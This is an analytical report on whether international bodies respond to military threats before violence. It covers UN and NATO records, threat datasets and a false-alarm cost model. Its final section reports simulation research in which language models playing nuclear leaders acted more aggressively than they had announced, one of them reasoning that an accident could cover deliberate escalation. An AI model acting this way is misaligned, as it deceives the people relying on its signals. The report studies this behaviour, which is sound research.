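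Lundgren and Klamberg (2022), in *Selective Attention*, looked at every year of civil conflict from 1989 to 2019 and found a looser connection between violence and the UN Security Council's attention. A conflict that killed 25 people in battle in a year had about a 35% chance of reaching the Council's agenda that year, and an otherwise identical one that killed 25,000 had only about a 60% chance. The Council discussed Sudan 244 times in those years but never discussed the civil war in Sri Lanka, which was just as long and deadly.

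The two studies disagree about which deaths are linked to the Council's attention. Binder and Golub found a link with civilian deaths but not with total battle deaths, while Lundgren and Klamberg found a link with battle deaths but no clear link with civilian deaths. This may be because Binder and Golub looked at when a conflict first reached the agenda, whereas Lundgren and Klamberg counted every year in which the Council discussed it.

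Neither study can show how the Council treats warnings, because both include a conflict only once it has killed 25 people in a year. They therefore compare small wars with larger ones. The data don't cover disputes between states, and even if they did, they would leave out Corvia's speech, exercise and radar lock.

### Acting before anyone has died

To find out whether the Council acts on warnings, researchers need a list of disputes that might turn violent but haven't. Self-determination disputes, in which an ethnic group wants more control over its territory, provide one. They involve groups that have fought wars, such as the Kurds in Iraq, as well as peaceful ones, such as the Scots.

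White, Cunningham and Beardsley (2018), in *Where, when, and how does the UN work to prevent civil war...*, examined the UN Security Council's resolutions on these disputes between 1960 and 2005 and found that the Council does act before violence. It was much more likely to do so if the dispute had been violent in the past or could spread to or from nearby countries. Other danger signs had no significant influence, including divisions within the self-determination movement, related groups across the border and the country's type of government.

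The Council acts on warnings, but the warnings it acts on are mostly earlier or nearby violence. This fits the record on reported threats, where nearly all the resolutions concerned governments that had already used force or been accused of it.

In a blog post about the study, White, Cunningham and Beardsley suggest that governments resist outside scrutiny of their internal affairs, and that a past war or a war in a neighboring country is a more objective sign of danger. They mention the Council's "Horizon Scanning" briefings, which were meant to encourage prevention but ended in 2013, partly because governments objected to the topics. If this explanation is right, a reporting rule would work better with triggers, such as a radar lock, that an official can check without judging another government's character.

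### Why raw comparisons mislead

Comparing the disputes in which the UN acted with the rest doesn't reliably show whether early action works, because the UN chooses its cases. Suppose there are 100 disputes. Twenty are dangerous, and ten of those would become wars if nobody intervened. The other 80 are mild, and four of them will become wars. The UN acts only in the dangerous disputes and prevents five of the ten wars. Someone who compared the two groups would find war in 25% of the disputes with UN action and 5% of those without, and could wrongly conclude that the UN causes wars.

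*The United Nations at 50*, a study of ethnic crises between states from 1947 to 1994, found that severe violence was more likely when the UN was involved. This could simply mean that the UN went to the worst crises.

Kathman, Benson and Diehl (2023), in *Punching before the Bell Rings*, found that in civil wars between 1989 and 2014, fighters attacked civilians more after the UN Security Council passed resolutions suggesting that peacekeepers might come, but before any arrived. The fighters may have been trying to gain ground while they could. But the Council may also have passed more resolutions where it expected the violence to get worse.

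Selection bias can also make the UN look more effective than it is. If diplomats prefer disputes that are already close to a settlement, their efforts will look successful even if they achieve nothing.

### Whether early diplomacy works

Beardsley, Cunningham and White (2015) make the best attempt to deal with this problem in *Resolving Civil Wars before They Start*. They studied 142 self-determination movements between 1960 and 2005 and recorded, for each year, whether a new armed conflict had begun, defined as at least 25 battle deaths after at least two years of peace.

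They assumed that a resolution's influence fades, so they gave each one a weight that halves every four years. After *t* years the weight is 0.5^(*t*/4), so a resolution passed in 1990 counts as 1 that year, 0.5 in 1994 and 0.25 in 1998. They then added up the weights and estimated how the chance of war in one year depended on the previous year's total, controlling for national income, democracy, the number of factions in the movement and several other variables.

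A new war was about 60% less likely just after a resolution that ordered mediation, fact-finding or other diplomacy aimed directly at a dispute. For example, a movement with a 5% chance of going to war in a given year would have a 2% chance. The result also held for movements that had never fought a war, so it doesn't come only from preventing old wars from restarting.

Other actions had different results:

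- Condemnations had no statistically significant relationship with the start of war.
- Sanctions aimed directly at a dispute went with more war, though four of the five wars that followed them were in the Balkans.
- Sanctions imposed over some other problem in the same country or region went with about 40% less war.
- New deployments of troops had no significant effect on the disputes they were meant for, but almost eliminated new wars in related disputes nearby.

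The difference between diplomacy and condemnation is the most important finding for reporting. If these results carry over to disputes between states, a report that brought in a mediator would help Meland more than one that led to a statement of concern, which would do little.

Beardsley, Cunningham and White checked whether their results could be explained by which cases the Council chooses to act on. In one test they modelled the Council's decision to act and the outbreak of war together. This required factors that influence the Council but not the risk of war, and they chose the Cold War and whether the country was Western, a permanent member or a permanent member's ally. Diplomacy was still linked to peace. The Cold War is a questionable choice because the superpowers armed rebels during it, which may have affected the risk of war, but the main results also held when a separate test included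 it as an ordinary control.

Only 11 of the 142 movements were the direct subject of Council diplomacy while they were at risk of war, so a few different outcomes could change the estimate a lot. Also, because permanent members can veto Council action, the disputes that received diplomacy may have been ones in which the great powers already preferred peace, or at least had no stake in a war. The study is reasonable evidence that early diplomacy helps when the Council can agree on it, but it provides little evidence about disputes in which one party is a permanent member.

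### Ukraine before and after the invasion

Russia's invasion of Ukraine was one of those disputes. It allows an unusually close comparison because the same organisations had to respond to Russia's threat and then, within weeks, to its attack.

By early 2022, Russia had between 100,000 and 190,000 soldiers near Ukraine, depending on the estimate, and NATO's secretary general said they had brought medical units and supplies. Jankovic and Roeben (2024), in *The threat of Russia's force in Ukraine*, argue that this was a recognisable threat even though Russia denied planning to invade. They use a test from the international inquiry into the 2008 war in Georgia, which treated a show of force as hostile if, among other things, it was non-routine, suspiciously timed, close to the border and staged like a real clash.

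Governments were less certain at the time that Russia would invade Ukraine. The United States had been warning of an invasion since December 2021. But Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, asked the world not to panic, and President Erdoğan of Turkey called an invasion unrealistic.

The Security Council met on 31 January 2022. Russia opposed the discussion, so the members voted on whether to hold it. Ten voted in favour, Russia and China voted against, and India, Gabon and Kenya abstained. Russia's representative said that the location of Russian troops within Russia was a domestic matter. The Council adopted no resolution that day, or when it discussed the crisis again on 17, 21 and 23 February.

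On 11 February Ukraine used the Vienna Document, the OSCE's transparency rules, to demand that Russia explain its military activity near the border. Two days later Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, said Russia had not answered within the 48-hour limit and asked for a meeting with Russia and the other members.

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The next day 11 members of the UN Security Council voted for a draft resolution deploring the invasion. Russia vetoed it, and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained. On 27 February the Council called an emergency session of the General Assembly by a procedural vote, which no member can veto. On 2 March the Assembly demanded that Russia withdraw, by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions.

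Months of warnings produced only inconclusive meetings at the Security Council, while 141 countries condemned Russia in the General Assembly within a week of the invasion. The Council's own position changed less. Ten members were willing to discuss the build-up and eleven were willing to condemn the invasion, and Russia could veto a resolution on either date. The big difference was the Assembly vote, but nobody had asked the Assembly to condemn the build-up in January, so we don't know how many of the 141 would have done so. Probably far fewer would have, since even Ukraine was playing down the danger.

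The invasion also ended the doubt about what Russia intended, and governments may have been responding to that clarity as much as to the attack. If so, better evidence about a threat could produce a stronger response before anyone is hurt. Better evidence would not help much if governments were responding to the violence itself.

The Vienna Document request is a discouraging precedent for reporting rules. The threshold for a request was low, Ukraine used the procedure correctly, and Russia ignored it. Russia's silence was still informative to other governments, since a state with an innocent explanation would normally give one. Some governments had already acted on the warnings outside any international body, including Britain, which started flying anti-tank missiles to Ukraine in January. None of this prevented the invasion, but Ukraine had more weapons when it came.

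### NATO's two triggers

NATO is a useful test because it has separate rules for threats and attacks. Under Article 4 of its founding treaty, members consult whenever one of them thinks a member's "territorial integrity, political independence or security" is threatened, as The Conversation's *Ukraine invasion* explains. Under Article 5, an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all of them, according to NATO's *Collective defence and Article 5* (2025). PBS's *NATO allies held Article 4 consultations after Russian drone incursion* notes that consulting under Article 4 does not automatically lead to action under Article 5.

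NATO members have invoked Article 5 once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They have formally invoked Article 4 nine times, all since 2003. The table below follows the list in Kommersant's *Как применялась 4-я статья устава НАТО* and takes some details of the triggers from the Belfer Center's *NATO's Article 5 Explained*.

| Date | Who asked | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 2003 | Turkey | War was likely in neighbouring Iraq |
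| June 2012 | Turkey | Syria had shot down a Turkish reconnaissance jet |
| October 2012 | Turkey | Syrian shells had killed five Turkish citizens |
| March 2014 | Poland | Russia had occupied Crimea |
| July 2015 | Turkey | Terrorist attacks had killed about 30 people |
| February 2020 | Turkey | Syrian air strikes had killed Turkish soldiers |
| February 2022 | Eight eastern members | Russia had invaded Ukraine |
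| September 2025 | Poland | 19 Russian drones had entered its airspace |
| September 2025 | Estonia | Three Russian fighters had entered its airspace, which Russia denied |

Although Article 4 covers threats, NATO members have mostly used it after violence. Four requests followed attacks on the member's own people or aircraft, and two followed Russia's use of force against Ukraine. The two requests in 2025 followed incursions. Only Turkey's request in 2003 came before any force or incursion. No member invoked the article over the Russian build-up in the winter of 2021–22 until the day of the invasion, when the eight eastern members did.

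NATO may still have discussed the build-up, because it describes consultation as part of its daily business and ambassadors can discuss a threat without anyone citing Article 4. The nine requests show when governments wanted to be seen consulting, and those governments may have started to worry earlier.

NATO responded to Turkey's warning in 2003 by strengthening the defences on Turkey's border with Iraq. Belgium, France and Germany had first held up the planning for several days because they thought it would make war look inevitable. In October 2012, after the deaths from Syrian shelling, Turkey asked for Patriot air-defence missiles and NATO provided them. After Poland's request in 2025, NATO started an operation to protect its eastern airspace within two days of the drone incursion, and several members sent fighter jets, according to Gândul's *Țările din flancul estic au accesat de 3 ori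 articolul 4*. On this small sample, NATO's practical response to a warning looked much like its responses to violence, though Turkey may have asked only because it expected NATO to agree.

No NATO member had formally invoked Article 4 in 2026 by 25 November, although several had reason to. A drone crashed into a block of flats in Galați, Romania. In October, drones hit merchant ships in the Black Sea, including two in Bulgaria's exclusive economic zone. Vesti.bg's *Войната до брега ни* describes the debate in Bulgaria about whether to invoke Article 4. In November, two missiles and a drone entered Polish airspace.

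NATO's ambassadors met about the Polish case on 23 November without a formal request, but the response was substantial. According to the statement reproduced in Enikos' *Στο πλευρό της Πολωνίας το NATO* (2026), they called the incident dangerous and said Russia bore full responsibility, and NATO's commander in Europe authorised the forward deployment of an early-warning aircraft.

One reason for the informality may be that NATO officials worry about overuse. Nakanune.ru's *В НАТО недовольны постоянным задействованием статьи 4 устава альянса* (2026), citing the publication Rapporteur, reports that the secretary general's office has advised members to hold back from invoking Article 4. Each request obliges the alliance to propose a solution or make an official statement, and officials fear that frequent use will devalue the article. This is a second-hand account in a Russian outlet, and nine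 requests in 77 years is not many. But it suggests that a low trigger is burdensome if every report requires a formal answer. A reporting rule for military AI could avoid some of that burden by letting the recipient reply with an acknowledgement and a question.

Nakanune.ru also reports that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has proposed an EU mechanism for incidents that threaten security but are not direct armed aggression. Drone incursions are the obvious example, and they resemble Corvia's radar lock more than its minister's speech.

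### Russia's nuclear threats in 2022

Words alone can draw a large international response if they are about nuclear weapons. On 27 February 2022, three days into the invasion of Ukraine, President Putin ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto higher alert. American officials said they saw no matching change in the forces' activity, so a reporting rule triggered only by conduct might have missed the episode. The General Assembly condemned the order in its resolution of 2 March. In June the members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons condemned all nuclear threats, explicit or implicit.

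Putin made another threat on 21 September, when he promised to defend Russian territory with every weapon available and added, "This is not a bluff". The American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had privately warned Russia of catastrophic consequences if it used nuclear weapons. On 4 November China's leader, Xi Jinping, said during a visit by the German chancellor that countries should oppose the use of nuclear weapons and threats to use them. Later that month the G20, which includes Russia, declared both "inadmissible".

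Russia did not use a nuclear weapon, even when its troops had to abandon the city of Kherson in November. Putin's language also softened. On 27 October he said a nuclear strike on Ukraine would make no political or military sense.

William Burns, then the director of the CIA, partly credited the international reaction, saying in December 2022 that the concerns raised by Xi and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, were having an effect on Russia. Burns had access to intelligence that outsiders lack, but he also had a reason to encourage China and India to keep objecting.

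The timing counts against this explanation, because Putin softened his remarks eight days before Xi's public statement and more than two weeks before the G20's. China may have complained privately earlier, but the United States had too, and the American warning carried the threat of a military response. Putin may also never have intended to use nuclear weapons. In March 2023 he announced that Russia would station nuclear weapons in Belarus, which suggests that the criticism did not stop his nuclear signalling for long.

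The case shows that governments and international bodies will respond to threats. Some evidence suggests that the response changed what Putin said, but nobody can show that it changed what he would have done. Russia was already fighting a major war, so this was not a case of threats without violence. Putin also made the threats on television, so nobody needed a reporting channel to learn about them.

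### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers could test whether international bodies respond to danger or only to deaths by estimating each dispute's risk of war month by month, using only what people knew at the time. They could then compare two disputes with the same risk, say 30%, one still peaceful and the other with several recent deaths. If the UN or NATO responded equally to both, that would suggest it was responding to danger, whereas a response only to the second would suggest that violence was the trigger. Researchers would have to include closed meetings and private calls, or they would mistake quiet diplomacy for inaction.

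To find out whether early action helps, researchers would need cases in which it was assigned almost at random. The Security Council's elected seats may provide such cases. Binder and Golub found that when four or more of the ten elected members were allies of a country in civil conflict, the conflict was about three times as likely to reach the agenda at any given moment. Elected members serve for two years, so a country's number of allies on the Council keeps changing, mostly for reasons unrelated to the dispute. Researchers could compare disputes in the same country in years when its allies held seats and years when they didn't. They would have to exclude allies that sought a seat because of the dispute. They would also have to start before the violence, which Binder and Golub did not do.

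Even a perfect study of the Council would not show how two hostile navies would use a direct line. The best evidence would come from the logs of existing military hotlines, but governments keep most of those secret. Without revealing what anyone said, they could publish how many calls each side made, how many concerned something that had not yet caused harm, how long the other side took to answer, and whether the forces then moved apart.

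## How often threats lead to force, and what false alarms cost

The case for reporting threats depends partly on how often they lead to force. Few governments would object to reporting threats if half of them led to an attack, but the people receiving the reports would soon stop reading them if only one in a thousand did. Political scientists have compiled large datasets of threats, disputes and crises, but the articles and summaries describing them do not give the share of threats that led to force. They give some related numbers that are easy to misread.

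### Threats that came with a demand

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) lists 210 compellent threats. Most other conflict datasets start from disputes rather than threats. In a compellent threat, one state demands that another make a change, such as withdrawing its troops or giving up territory, and threatens force if it refuses. Sechser included threats that may have been bluffs, because the target could not have been sure at the time. The dataset excludes threats without a clear demand and threats between states already at war with each other.

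The target fully complied in 87 of the 210 cases, or 41%. The other 59% didn't necessarily end in an attack, since some of those targets gave in partly, and a government that was bluffing may have done nothing when the target refused. Some of the 87 may have complied only after the threatening state attacked. Sechser recorded whether each threatening state used violence, so another researcher could count the threats that led to force and those that worked without it, but the article gives neither number.

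Threats succeeded more often when the threatening state also moved troops or made some other show of force. The target complied in half of the 162 cases with a show of force, but in only six of the 48 without one. The troop movements may have made the threats more convincing, or governments may have moved troops mainly when they were serious. Either way, the difference gives the middle position some support, though the effect Sechser measured was compliance, not the use of force.

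The Corvian minister's threat would probably not be in this dataset. Unless Melandian ships were already working beyond the line, "Do not cross the line" is a deterrent threat, meant to keep another state from doing something. Sechser left out China's 1950 warning to the United States not to cross the 38th parallel into North Korea for the same reason. China entered the war after American troops crossed it.

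Sechser cites two older studies of deterrent threats made to protect another state. Paul Huth found in 1988 that about 59% worked, and Vesna Danilovic found in 2002 that about 50% did among great powers. These figures are harder to interpret than Sechser's own, because when no attack comes, nobody can be sure that anyone had planned one.

### Disputes and crises

The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* is meant to include every case between 1816 and 2014 in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. It records the three separately, which makes it useful for this question, but other researchers have disputed much of the coding. *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data* makes major changes to about a third of the data, including dates, deaths and levels of hostility. *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation Dataset, 1816-2014* (Gibler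 and Miller, 2024) introduces a new dataset that corrects thousands of errors in the existing ones.

The new dataset contains 1,881 confrontations. The table sorts them by the most serious event in each, using counts from Gibler and Miller's (2023) *Summary Statistics of the Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Data Set*.

| Most serious action | Confrontations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of force | 62 | 3% |
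| Display of force, such as a mobilisation | 591 | 31% |
| Use of force | 1,126 | 60% |
| War | 102 | 5% |

The table records how far each confrontation went, not how it began, so it doesn't show that 97% of threats lead to something worse. A surprise attack without any threat also counts as a use of force. The table would be the same whether 62 or 558 of the more serious confrontations had included a threat. Since 62 confrontations stopped at a threat, half of all confrontations with a threat would have stopped there in the first case, but only a tenth in the second.

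The data probably also miss most threats. Gibler and Miller (2023), in *Summary Statistics of the Militarized Interstate Events (MIE) Data Set*, break the confrontations down into 28,011 events, of which 1,171 are threats. That is about six threats a year worldwide, and the United States and North Korea probably made more than six between them in 2017.

"Use of force" covers blockades and seizures as well as attacks. Nobody died in 1,303 of the 1,881 confrontations, so there were no deaths in more than half of those that reached force or war. Even if Meland knew exactly how often threats lead to force, Meland would not know how often they lead to a sunken patrol boat.

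The International Crisis Behavior Project's *Version 16* covers 512 crises between 1918 and 2021. The project counts a state as being in crisis when its leaders see a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a heightened chance of fighting. Meland would almost certainly be in a crisis after the radar lock. But if a government dismisses a threat, there is no crisis, so the threat is not in the data. The share of these crises that turned violent would therefore overestimate how often threats in general lead to violence.

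Iakhnis and James (2019), in *Near crises in world politics*, tried to fill part of this gap. They found 86 cases between 1918 and 2015 that never became crises, in which leaders felt threatened and short of time but did not see a heightened chance of fighting. Some involved deadly force, as when the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983 and the United States shot down an Iranian one in 1988, killing more than 250 people each time.

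The near-crisis project also suggests how hard it is to sort signals. Pairs of research assistants searched the news for each month, then the whole team debated the candidates and dropped about half. After further research, only about a quarter of the rest went straight into the dataset, and another tenth were left undecided. The researchers could draw on academic histories and decades of hindsight, which the staff of an incident channel would not have.

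Even a good average would hide large differences between threats. In *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024) studied the opening moves of 300 crises between 1963 and 2019. When a crisis began without violence, the other state was more likely to respond without violence if the initiator had a large military budget or many allies. Sechser found that targets were less likely to comply with states that outspent them on their armed forces, but the two findings are compatible because a government can refuse a demand without using violence. The evidence is fairly weak. The data supported only five of the paper's 18 hypotheses, and the paper reports correlations rather than the share of non-violent openings that led to violence.

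Two of the crises resemble Corvia and Meland's. In 1981 an American fleet held manoeuvres in the Gulf of Sirte, which Libya claimed as its own waters. Libya put its forces on full alert, and the United States then shot down two Libyan fighters. In the Cod Wars, the fishing disputes between Iceland and Britain in the 1970s, the opening act, the response and the reply were all non-violent by the paper's definition.

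### Why a threat that worked looks like a false alarm

Suppose Meland keeps its ships behind the line after the minister's warning, and nothing else happens. A researcher would record a threat that did not lead to force, and anyone checking Meland's report against what happened would call it a false alarm.

The report may not have been a false alarm. A false alarm is a report of a signal that *would* not have been followed by force, and nobody can observe what Corvia would have done if the ships had crossed. Corvia may have been bluffing, it may have been ready to attack but got what it wanted, or an ally may have talked it out of attacking. All three cases look the same in the data, but only the bluff would be a false alarm.

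This could affect a large share of cases. If all 87 targets that complied in Sechser's data did so before anyone fired, 41% of the threats would be false alarms in a simple count. Sechser counts the Soviet threat to France during the 1956 Suez crisis as a success, for example, though American pressure also helped end the French and British operation.

Sechser warns of a different problem with data on disputes and crises, which may leave out threats that worked immediately and threats that everyone ignored, because neither kind led to a confrontation. If these cases are missing, threats look more likely to lead to force than they are. Only 7% of the militarised disputes and 27% of the crises between 1918 and 2001 matched one of the 210 threats, even under generous matching rules. *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (Downes and Sechser, 2012) found that the datasets researchers most often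 use to study threats by democracies contain few successful threats.

### Forecasting war from the news

Governments could also use forecasts to decide whether to report a signal. In *Early warning signals for war in the news* (2014), the political scientist Thomas Chadefaux used a century of newspaper articles to build a weekly index of tension. The number of news items about conflict rose sharply before wars began. Using only information available at the time, he could predict the start of a war within the next few months with up to 85% confidence. For wars between states, some warning appeared more than a year ahead.

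This is a good reason to monitor threats, since many of those articles were presumably about speeches and troop movements. It is a weaker reason to require governments to notify one another, because the newspapers had already printed the information.

More recent forecasters have tried to express their uncertainty better. In the VIEWS prediction challenge, which Håvard Hegre and colleagues described in 2025, research teams forecast monthly deaths in armed conflicts and had to give probabilities for a range of outcomes instead of a single number. Governments need forecasts in this form because whether a report is worth making depends on how likely force is. But the teams forecast deaths by country and by small squares on a map, so a team could do well without being able to predict whether two particular navies were about to start shooting.

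### A thousand signals

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if force is rare. Suppose governments send 1,000 threatening signals a year and 20 of them precede the use of force. (These numbers are invented because the datasets can't supply real ones.) Suppose also that a monitor flags 90% of the signals that precede force and 10% of those that don't.

| | Force follows | No force follows | Total |
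|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags the signal | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Monitor does not flag it | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The monitor catches 18 of the 20 dangerous signals, but only 18 of its 116 reports, or about 15.5%, are right. Its staff would send nearly two false alarms a week.

Making the monitor more sensitive would hardly increase the share of its reports that are right. If it caught all 20 dangerous signals and still flagged 10% of the harmless ones, about 17% of its reports would be right. If it still caught 18 but flagged only 5% of the harmless ones, about 27% would be right.

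Starting with signals that more often precede force would help even more. If 100 of the 1,000 preceded force, the same monitor would produce 90 true reports and 90 false ones. This supports using a short list of triggers, such as radar locks, if they lead to force more often than speeches do. That seems likely, but none of the datasets above has a figure for radar locks.

### When a report is worth making

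A report that is probably wrong can still be worth making, in the same way that people buy fire insurance for houses that will probably not burn down. Let *p* be the chance that force follows the signal, *B* the benefit of a timely response, *r* the chance that anyone responds, and *C* the cost of a false alarm. On average, a report does more good than harm when

*p* × *r* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

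The left side is the expected benefit. Force has to be coming, and someone has to act on the report, before it does any good. The right side is the expected cost of raising the alarm for nothing. Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *r* × *B*)

Suppose that a timely response does 50 times as much good as a false alarm does harm, so *B* = 50 and *C* = 1. If someone always responds, *r* = 1 and the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. If someone responds only one time in ten, *r* = 0.1 and the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%. The monitor's reports are right 15.5% of the time, so they are well worth making in the first case but not quite in the second.

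The net gain for the year depends heavily on how often someone responds. If someone always responds, the 18 true reports add 900 and the 98 false ones subtract 98, for a net gain of 802. If someone responds a tenth of the time, the same monitor produces a net loss of 8, because the true reports add only 90. Reporting all 1,000 signals without the monitor would produce a net gain of just 20 if someone always responded and a net loss of 880 if they responded a tenth of the time.

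International bodies have seldom acted on threats before any violence, so *r* is probably low for a letter to the Security Council but may be much higher for a direct call between two navies. *C* also varies. A false alarm may take up ten minutes of an officer's time, or it may make recipients less likely to believe the next report. NATO officials reportedly fear that overusing Article 4 would have this second effect. This table gives the lowest *p* at which a report is worth making, with *B* still at 50.

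| Chance that someone responds | *C* = 1 | *C* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 9% |
| 50% | 4% | 17% |
| 10% | 17% | 50% |

The rule gives different results for Corvia and Meland's five events. After the sinking in (e), *p* is 1 and there can be no false alarm, which is the main attraction of reporting only force. But *B* then covers only the next attack, since the patrol boat has already sunk. *B* is also low for the minister's speech in (a), because Meland has already heard it. If *B* were only 2 for the speech, the chance of force would have to exceed a third even if someone always responded to the report. For the radar lock in (c), *B* is large if the report arrives within minutes but close to zero by the next day.

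The calculation favors reporting the false alert in (d). Once Meland has found the error, *p* is the chance that Corvia will react to the alert with force. *r* is high if Corvia believes the explanation, and *C* is mainly embarrassment.

Nuclear threats are harder to fit into the rule. If a timely response is worth 5,000 instead of 50, a report is worth making at a probability of 0.2%, even if only one report in ten gets a response. By that standard, governments should report almost any nuclear remark. But a false alarm about a nuclear attack could also do far more harm than one about a patrol boat, so raising *B* while leaving *C* at 1 would be a mistake.

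### What the rule leaves out

Governments change their behaviour in response to reporting, which the rule does not account for. If Corvia knows that Meland will report any exercise near the line, it may prepare its next attack in secret. If half of the 20 dangerous signals disappeared this way, the monitor would produce 9 true reports and the same 98 false ones, so about 8% would be right. Reports might also embarrass governments out of making casual threats. If half of the harmless signals disappeared instead, 27% of the reports would be right. A government might also fake signals to waste its rival's attention. Nobody knows which of these effects would be largest.

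Reports can also prevent the attacks they warn about, and then they look like false alarms. Suppose someone responds to every report and the responses prevent 17 of the 18 attacks. At the end of the year, force has followed only one of the 116 reports, or less than 1%. An auditor who took this as the value of *p* would find it below the 2% threshold and recommend closing the channel, even though it had helped prevent 17 attacks.

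To avoid this mistake, the auditor would need to know what would have happened without the reports. The auditor could compare signals that barely met the threshold with signals that barely missed it. The two groups should be about equally dangerous, but governments would have reported only one of them. If force followed less often in the reported group, the reports probably helped. With only 20 dangerous signals a year, collecting enough cases might take many years.

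This comparison also requires a record of the signals that nobody reported. The decision rule counts a benefit only when someone responds, so it gives such a record no value. If *r* is zero, no report is justified under the rule, even though a log of threats and what followed them would eventually provide the base rate that the existing datasets lack. When someone responds a tenth of the time, each of the monitor's reports has an expected benefit of 0.78 and an expected cost of 0.84, so a record worth even 0.07 would justify the report.

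But a government's own log would usually serve the same purpose, as long as it included all 1,000 signals, not just the 116 that the monitor flagged. Otherwise the staff could not look back and find out why the monitor missed two of them.

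## Whether AI makes military signals harder to read

The figures on how often threats lead to force come from crises in which people made the threats and other people interpreted them. If AI makes signals harder to interpret, those figures may understate the danger, and the case for early reporting would be stronger. But people misread one another's signals before AI too, so this argument needs evidence that AI-enabled signals mislead more often, or with worse results, than other military signals.

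AI could make military signals harder to read by shortening the time for decisions, obscuring whether anyone intended an act, giving its own users wrong information, setting off other automated systems or producing fake statements.

### Less time to decide

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell by more than 9% within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another's sales. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* argues that military AI could escalate a conflict in the same way. Two automated systems might respond to each other faster than anyone could intervene, or commanders might defer to software they had no time to check. In the paper's example, a system warns that Russian tanks are crossing the Suwałki Gap, on the border between Poland and Lithuania, and proposes several responses. Commanders with only minutes to act might rely on it entirely.

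Testing each system separately may not prevent this. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that errors acceptable in one system can compound when many interact, and that systems that adapt to each other can form feedback loops. Suppose Corvia and Meland each program their patrol boats to respond to a close approach by moving closer. Each boat could pass its own navy's tests, but the two would collide when they met.

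The stock market is a loose analogy, because a trading program can place an order instantly while a drone has to reach its target. The center gives no real example of a flash war, and Hammond and colleagues note that interacting groups of advanced AI agents are still fairly rare.

Even if the danger is real, reports could help only when escalation takes hours or days. If two machines go from a signal to the use of force in seconds, no government can send a report in between. The center instead proposes a treaty requiring "circuit breakers", which would pause or scale back AI-driven attacks when a measure of escalation rose too fast. That measure might count combatants, fronts and types of weapon, so it would mostly react after the fighting had begun.

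### Acts that nobody intended

The most direct evidence about signals comes from a simulation in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Three language models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced its intended action, and then chose its actual one. Its options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

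The models did what they had announced about 70% of the time. Claude and GPT-5.2 managed 72–75% and Gemini only 50%. Claude's average conceals a large difference between minor and serious actions, which Payne placed on a scale up to 1,000. (The use of tactical nuclear weapons starts at 450.)

| Level of Claude's action | Matched its signal | Milder than its signal | More aggressive than its signal |
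|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| 200–500 | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| Above 500 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

An opponent that learned to trust Claude on small matters would have been badly misled on large ones. The opponents could see this pattern in their record of earlier turns, but they did not adapt to it. Similarly, a government that reports minor incidents honestly may be less honest about a serious one.

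Payne also added accidents to the game. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5–15% chance that the game would replace it with one that was one to three steps more severe. Only that model was told about the accident, so its opponent could not distinguish it from deliberate escalation. Accidents happened in 86% of the games. In one game, Claude reasoned that its own accident could provide cover for deliberate nuclear posturing.

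This closely resembles Meland's problem after the radar lock in (c), but the rules of the game made the confusion almost inevitable because the opponent saw only the action. The rules also gave territory to whichever side escalated further, and enough territory won the game, so a side often benefited from doing more than it had announced.

A more basic limitation is that no people played. Human leaders bluff too, so without a human score for comparison, the 70% figure does not show that AI makes signals less reliable.

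Automation might even make some threats clearer. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because the systems leave people less control. But automation would make the minister's warning clearer only if Meland could check how Corvia had programmed the drones.

### Tools that misread the other side

The false alert in (d) began with an error inside Meland's own headquarters. Erskine and Miller think commanders may be slow to catch such errors because people tend to trust computer output. Language models could make this worse, since their fluent answers look carefully reasoned and users may forget that those answers are statistical predictions.

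Software can also fail in ways its users don't expect. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Such a model's performance may drift after deployment without the operators noticing.

The models in Payne's games were fairly good at forecasting their opponents' moves. Claude's forecasts missed by an average of 85 points on the 1,000-point scale, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. But the forecasts could be badly wrong when a deadline approached. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without deadlines and lost all four of its matches against the other models, but with deadlines it became much more aggressive and won six out of eight. On the last turn of one game with a deadline, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2 often failed to do what it threatened, and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear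 strikes, which the accident rule then turned into all-out nuclear war.

People too can put too much confidence in a rival's past restraint, as India did with China in 1962. A headquarters that replaced an analyst with a model might only change the source of this error.

Language models do have a less familiar weakness in that they can give different answers to the same question. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios, varying which country the model advised and how the situation was described. They asked every version five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the prompts. On 24%, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others.

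In otherwise identical situations, the models also recommended a nuclear threat or strike more often when advising North Korea (31% of the time) than when advising the United States (10%). Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this gap may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine.

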